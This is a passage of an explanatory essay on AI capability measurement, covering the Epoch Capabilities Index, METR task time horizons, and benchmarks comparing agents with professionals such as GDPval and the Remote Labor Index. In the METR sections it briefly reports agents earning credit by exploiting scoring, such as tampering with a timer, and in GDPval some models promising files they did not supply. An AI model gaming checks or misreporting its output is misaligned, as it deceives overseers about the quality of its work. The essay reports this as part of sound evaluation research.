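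People also compensate for some of their own weaknesses. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives the example of a procrastinating student who works twice as hard after getting a D, and argues that noticing and correcting their own errors lets people recover even when a machine is better at the individual steps. If that is right, metacognition deserves more than a tenth of the weight in any average, because it limits the damage from other weaknesses.

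### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average has another practical problem, which is that models rarely take the same tests. Older models were never tried on the newest benchmarks, and recent ones would get nearly everything right on the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by placing models and 41 benchmarks on a single scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat exams of different difficulty:

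chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When applied to an exam question, the formula gives the chance that a student answers correctly. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks, so the result is the model's expected score. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

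A program searches for the values of θ, d and a that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings of model and benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

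For example, Epoch AI places ARC-AGI, the original version of the visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, at the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ability of 150, a(θ − d) on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × 4.6 ≈ 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.97)) ≈ 72%. The same model should get about 59% on WeirdML. The other rows apply the formula to two of the strongest models of late 2026, so they are predictions rather than recorded scores.

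| Ability | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (GPT-5) | 72% | 59% |
| 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 99.3% | 87% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 99.8% | 91% |

ARC-AGI clearly distinguishes between models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but it is saturated for the leading models, whose expected scores differ by half a point. On WeirdML, the leading models' expected scores still differ by about 4 points.

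Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set the record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026). The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Epoch AI puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a second composite, also ranks Fable 5.2 first, with OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

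These numbers don't measure how close a model is to human level. The index has no maximum and no human reference point, and people would be hard to place on it. Many educated adults can solve ARC-AGI puzzles in a few minutes but can only guess at GPQA Diamond questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. But a person's single θ can't be both above and below the same model's. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities, and say they assumed one for simplicity.

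Equal distances on the index also don't necessarily represent equal differences in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the statistical model sets the intervals. This problem is greatest near perfect scores. On the ARC-AGI curve, a score of 99% implies an ability of about 167 and a score of 99.9% implies about 178, so a handful of questions could be worth 11 points if the index relied on that benchmark alone. Epoch AI's current method trims perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting, and Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The ranking of models is more reliable than the gaps between them, but it can also be uncertain.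 For example, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

A high rank doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's top two models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and neither met the standard expected of an employee.

### Whether abilities rise together

The index would be of little use if a model's scores on different benchmarks were unrelated. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test scores.

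AI models usually show at least as strong a pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac's earlier analysis, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found 66%. Krakauer found 90% using 19 models and five benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half. A 2023 study found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of models and tests.

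Much of the agreement could come from differences in when the models were released. If you tested children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet would have bigger vocabularies, because both grow with age. Later AI models are likewise better at nearly everything, whether or not one ability drives the others. Krakauer tried to control for this by comparing models from the same period, and the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure rests on only four models, so chance could account for the drop.

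The "Claudiness" in Epoch AI's title is a second, weaker factor that also suggests specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general score predicted on tasks where they acted as agents, and worse on vision and mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), Lee reported that Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Three points is less than three months of progress at the recent rate, so the leading models are much more like each other than like a person.

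A strong common factor can coexist with severe jaggedness. The statistics measure whether models that are better at one task are also better at another, not how good they are by human standards. If every model were excellent at calculus and very poor at reading floor plans, and each new model improved slightly at both, the two skills could still be perfectly correlated.

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and improve together only because developers pay to train all of them. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

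The two accounts lead to different forecasts about judgement. If the deep account is right, models that improve at mathematics and coding should also get better at choosing research projects, even though nobody can quickly score those choices. On the contingent account, they would improve at this only as far as developers found a way to train for it. Existing benchmarks can't show which account is right, because nearly all of them consist of tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual ability that developers haven't trained for and checking whether it rises with the general score. Work without quick feedback is a good candidate because developers find it hardest to train for.

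## Task length as a measure of ability

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that METR updates as models come out, uses human working time as its unit, whereas a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't correspond to any amount of work that a manager would recognise. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing, according to a fitted curve.

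The chart of these horizons against release dates has become famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It also says many people who post the chart online take it to mean AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The growth could be real without supporting that conclusion, because the tasks behind the chart are a particular kind of work.

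### From timed people to a fitted curve

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and can be scored by a program. Each also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

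METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. When there are no reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking that the task worked.

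The agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look through the runs for any that earned credit by exploiting the scoring, and the reviewers rescore those. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the agent succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% horizon is h, because setting t = h gives P = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The exponent β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A program searches for the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

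The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p. Solving for t, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) does, gives

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a β of 0.56 would therefore have an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.56) ≈ 12 × 0.084, or about one hour.

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
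|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 34% |
| 120 hours | 22% |

The same agent can therefore have a 50% horizon of twelve hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. The gap is wide because the curve is shallow. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be six hours. The 80% figure matters much more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, though the agent would still fail one in five tasks of that length.

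The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks it looked at that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. An employer whose task falls in the first group could rely on the agent completely, but can't tell from the horizon which group a new task belongs to.

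The 80% figure is also the less trustworthy of the two. METR doesn't estimate it separately, because two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that an agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent gets better at very long tasks, because the fitted curve becomes flatter. The note says a more flexible curve would be better. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, puts the error in the 80% horizons at an order of magnitude. A 99% horizon read off the curve would be unreliable for the same reason. In the example above it would be about 12 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

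### From seconds to a working week

METR introduced the measure in March 2025. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. The longest horizon then doubled roughly every seven months until early 2025. An exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a straight line.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below are from that release, and the last two are from later in 2026.

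| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

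Growth now looked faster. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it fell to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the tasks rather than the models. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

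By then the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 software tasks in it that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least once, and four of them reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate where the curve crosses 50%, so the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small choices in the analysis began to matter too. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which it reports cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

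In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues replaced the exhausted task suite with one that includes tasks up to 200 hours long. They estimated that the best public models could complete tasks about a working week long, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. That rate means tenfold growth in a year. The ends of the interval mean about fiftyfold and fivefold, so it is very uncertain how long a task models will be able to complete by the end of 2027.

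Forecasts made during the year have had mixed success. *METR time horizons*, an essay on LessWrong, also calculated tenfold annual growth early in 2026, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate shows no such slowdown yet. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours in March, after the Opus 4.6 result. The November estimate of a working week is close to the top of the January range and well below the March figure, though the comparison is rough because the November suite contains more open-ended tasks.

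### What the hours refer to

The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial and error.

The horizon also doesn't measure what share of a job an agent can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an experienced employee's work, because the task times come from people who were new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. A programmer who has maintained the same software for years might need twenty minutes to fix a fault that would take an outsider two hours. If an agent can also fix it, METR credits the agent with a two-hour task, although it has saved the company only twenty minutes of work.

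The tasks are also tidier than most work. Real jobs involve other people, and often no program can score the result. METR found in 2025 that agents did worse on its messier tasks. It later found that they scored substantially lower when people assessed the whole result than when automatic tests did. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for the next programmer to maintain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at the 80% level, horizons estimated from work inside OpenAI and Google are more than thirty times shorter than those estimated from benchmarks.

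A model's horizon also differs between fields. METR compared several other domains with software and found similar exponential growth, starting from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model had a 40-hour horizon in software and a horizon a hundred times shorter in another field, it would manage only 24-minute tasks in that field. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the weaker field would be about two years behind.

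It is much less certain that AI's abilities in other fields are growing that fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found no clear speed-up on a fourth measure, the machine-learning problems of WeirdML, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. AI may have improved at the older, slower pace on work that can't be checked automatically, and the doubling time for software tasks can't show whether it did.

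Even within AI research, a longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster progress. The time an agent saves on a task longer than its horizon depends on how researchers divide the work with it and how much of its output they redo. METR says that estimating this saving needs much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

### How well the numbers hold up

The human completion times are the weakest part of the measurement. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 had actual human timings, and most of the times in the November suite are also estimates. Actual timings are scarce because they are expensive to collect. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Doing the same for fifty 200-hour tasks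 would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November, is the best test of how much this matters. It recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

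Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the levels, because the doubling time depends only on the ratios between models' horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratios stay the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler notes that this could have happened if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. METR's times for the long tasks would then be shorter than an ordinary professional's, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

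METR averages only the successful attempts, which also pulls the times down. If two of five people finish a task in three hours and the other three give up after eight, it goes into the data as a three-hour task. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The testers' lack of context pushes the times up, since an insider would need less time than any of the five, but nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out.

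A second group of objections concerns the curve. *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, argued that there was too little data for reliable conclusions, noting that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Version 1.1 narrowed this to between 2.8 and 12 hours. One reply was that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic formula, because many other curves produce it too. That is a good defence of the past trend, but not of forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth models to the version 1.1 data. The models matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

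In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

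Some of the rapid growth after GPT-4 came from crossing this easy stretch. The models of late 2025 and 2026 are well beyond it, so it can't explain their gains. As on the Epoch index, the size of a gap between two models is hard to interpret. An agent that can do tasks that take a person ten hours isn't twice as able as one that can do five-hour tasks.

Some of the agents' successes in the November suite came from exploiting the scoring. An agent asked to make a program faster might, for example, tamper with the timer. METR's reviewers look for such runs, and version 1.1 had already rewritten or removed tasks that made cheating easy, but any exploit they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon. Agents also did worse on the costlier tasks, so the overall figure may overstate their ability on expensive work.

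The software that runs the agents also has some effect on the measured horizon. When METR changed to a new testing system in January, it ran the same tasks on the old and new systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These shifts are well inside the published intervals, but they are a reason to give little weight to a 20% difference between models.

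### Whether a very long task is one task

As horizons reach weeks, it becomes less clear what they measure. Cotra observes that a one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, is almost impossible to divide between people because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is hard to divide. A month's work is fairly easy to divide, and any sensible manager would split a project of several years among a team. Cotra suspects that most big software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. A colleague has suggested measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

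If that suspicion is right, the horizon may stop mattering past some point. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could in principle carry out a project of any size, with some managing and the rest doing the pieces. Agents have already worked far beyond their measured horizons. By March 2026 they had written a web browser and a compiler, either of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and both jobs came with unusually exact specifications. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons of more than a hundred hours on work of that kind.

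Most projects start without an exact specification, so someone has to work one out. Cotra doubts that a hierarchy of agents would fully succeed without members who understand the whole project, because human teams benefit a great deal from knowledge that never gets into their planning documents. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that knowledge could itself be a two-month task.

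## Quality of finished work compared with professionals

A program can score the results of most of METR's tasks, but most professional work produces something like a report, a floor plan or an advertisement, and a person has to judge whether it is good enough. Two large benchmarks use paid human judges, and their results look contradictory. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts have rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in about 74% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the best AI agent matched a paid freelancer on 16% of projects in July 2026 and 21% by late October.

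### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, counting an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks are done on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

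Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. The average task takes about seven hours. To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation reads the request and compares unlabelled versions of the work, which takes more than an hour. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's version at least as good as the professional's.

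One of the tasks is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets incoming members stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge has to write a guide to booking these stays, as a branded PDF that works in print and on screen. One attached document lists the steps and another contains the screenshots. A good answer puts the right screenshot beside each step, leaves nothing out and looks professional. Somebody else has already decided the team needs a guide, worked out the procedure and taken the screenshots.

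In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against professionals 47.6% of the time. The *GDPval* poster for the machine-learning conference ICLR (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reported a top rate of about 74%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), attributes that score to GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis also runs the published tasks, but it uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, so its scores can't be converted into a rate against people.

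If 14% of comparisons were ties, a second expert who did the same tasks equally well would win 43% and so have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% is well above that. Individual comparisons are noisy, though. Two experts grading the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The blinding was also imperfect, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

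The strongest models of 2025 came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer. They lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't supply it. GPT-5 had the fewest such failures and lost mainly on formatting, though some of its formatting errors were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling it to convert its pages to images and inspect them. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

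Work that loses a comparison with a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. The experts rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and in 23% they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human's. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. At most 18% of its work (0.61 × 29%) was therefore unfit for use, even though experts usually ranked it below the professional's. About 3% of the losses, or up to one in 55 of all deliverables, were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That rate would rule out unsupervised use in a clinic.

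### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). After checking these and adding a few from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The projects took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and half cost $200 or less. Most produced visual or audio work, such as a 3D model, an animation or a piece of music.

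An agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still be unprofessional.

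One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise, a narrow stone with pointed ends. The freelancer received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a new 3D model with photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. An AI agent doing the same job had to work out the ring's shape from the photograph, replace the stone and redesign the prongs that hold it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier AI models, but a client wouldn't have accepted it because the prongs were crude and rounded.

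| When | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

The Decoder and other outlets reported 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explained that this score covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Center for AI Safety later published 15.8%. The October figure comes from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, which placed GPT-6 Astra second at 20.83%. The top two scores correspond to 51 and 50 projects, a difference too small to rank the models. Even if the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error on a score of 21% would be about 5 percentage points either way.

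More time and better tools account for some of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little preinstalled software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software, so most of the growth since then probably comes from the models.

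Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page classifies the failures of the first agents. Some projects are counted in more than one category. About 46% of failures involved amateurish quality and 36% involved missing or unfinished parts, such as a truncated video. Corrupt or wrong files affected 18%, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

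Newer agents can fail in ways that are harder to see. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a malformed block. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead of human evaluators, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be used to track progress but not to measure how much work was acceptable.

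The human verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. High agreement when most of the work is plainly bad is weak evidence that evaluators would agree about borderline work, which becomes more common as agents improve.

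### Tests that score each part of the work

Other benchmarks check the result against a list of requirements instead of comparing whole pieces of work. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take professionals about two hours each. In one, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. Its folder contains details of the breach and the relevant articles, mixed with another client's files and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge checks the facts in the answer.

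The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5% (± 4.7 points). Mercor has since released version 1.1 of the tasks, so the two scores may not be comparable, but the revision alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. There is no human score for comparison. The task writers used AI models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may be less like ordinary office work than their subjects suggest.

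*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. A team led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks across 55 fields from work that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. Programs do most of the scoring. For example, an agent might have to write instructions for a machine that cuts metal parts. The agent scores zero if the cutting tool would hit something it shouldn't. Otherwise, its score depends on how accurate the finished surface would be.

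The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24% of the public tasks. On the easiest group, it earned 65% of the available credit but got full marks on only 38% of tasks. No agent completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group. Sun and colleagues formed that group from tasks that most agents fail completely, which partly explains the near-zero scores. They also examined Claude Opus 4.7's failures and attributed about three quarters to misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they put down to a lack of specialist knowledge. All these scores come from mid-2026 models, and stronger ones have since appeared.

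Strict marking has a large effect on such scores. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 healthcare and finance tasks that would take a professional roughly 14 to 17 hours. A typical task has about 50 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 24% of attempts. If the criteria were independent, a model with a 97.3% chance of meeting each one would have about a 25% chance of meeting all 50 (0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.25). A manager might be willing to correct one or two slips in fifty, but one wrong figure near the start of a valuation can make everything after it worthless. Finley and colleagues saw agents carry wrong inputs through analyses that were otherwise consistent.

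### How 74% and 16% can both be right

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average time for a person | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly documents and research, 44 occupations | 7 hours | An expert prefers it or calls a tie | 74% (early 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI judge checks the facts | 75.5% (late 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 digital fields | Hours to weeks | Full marks, mostly from a program | 24% (June 2026) |
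| DAYJOB | Healthcare and finance | 14 to 17 hours | Every criterion met | 24% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D | 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept it | 21% (October 2026) |

Comparing 74 with 16 understates the gap between GDPval and the RLI, because those scores come from different models. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the RLI at a medium one. The later Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents and 21% on the RLI. The RLI must measure something different from the other two tests, because both models scored far lower on it.

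The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval tasks mainly require research and writing, and the answer is usually a document or a spreadsheet, which a model can produce by writing text and code. An RLI project may require an agent to look at a shape, change it in specialised software and look again. The RLI also excludes some work that its viewing software couldn't display, such as back-end programming. Models are strong at back-end programming, so an index of all freelance work would give a higher figure.

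The average RLI project takes four times as long as the average GDPval task, but length may not explain the difference in results. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on the longer RLI projects, and perhaps slightly better. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The longer projects may happen to be of kinds that suit AI, so length could still matter within a single kind of work, as it does on GDPval. But METR's method of fitting success against human time doesn't work across such varied projects, and an agent's time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to whether it can design a ring.

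GDPval and the RLI also define success differently, and it isn't clear which standard is harder to meet. A usable report that is slightly worse than the professional's loses on GDPval, but could pass on the RLI if it met the brief as well as the professional's did. If the professional's version was poor, a model could win on GDPval with work that no client would accept. In the severity ratings, experts considered many of GPT-5's losing answers usable, which suggests that GDPval's standard is the harder one to meet for office documents. The choice of standard can change a result. In an MIT study reported by Fortune (2026), models reached a quality score of 7 on about 65% of tasks in late 2025, but their chance of reaching 9, the score for "superior" work, never exceeded 50%.

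Finally, the people who produced the human work for the RLI and GDPval had different incentives. RLI freelancers chose which past projects to sell, for $41 on average, and may have offered their best. GDPval's professionals prepared their tasks for the benchmark, and Brand and Burnham don't know how OpenAI paid them or whether they took as much care as they would for a client. Both effects would make the RLI's freelancers harder to beat than GDPval's professionals. Nobody has measured how a second freelancer would do on the RLI. By the reasoning used for GDPval, an equally good freelancer would match or beat the original work a little over half the time, so human level on the RLI is probably nearer 50% or 60% than 100%.

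### What a score near 100% would show

Brand and Burnham mainly criticise the tasks for being too self-contained. The agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one result. On GDPval and the RLI, it gets all the information it needs and nothing else. An employee usually has to find out what the boss wants, search through years of files and remember that the company changed its policy last month. The criticism applies less to the RLI, because a freelancer often starts with only a brief and a few files.

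A clear request removes much of the need for judgement. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Finley and colleagues deliberately wrote brief requests, some based on a false premise, and found that agents accepted premises that the files contradicted. This is close to the failure Brian Cantwell Smith had in mind, where the system doesn't notice that a description no longer fits the world.

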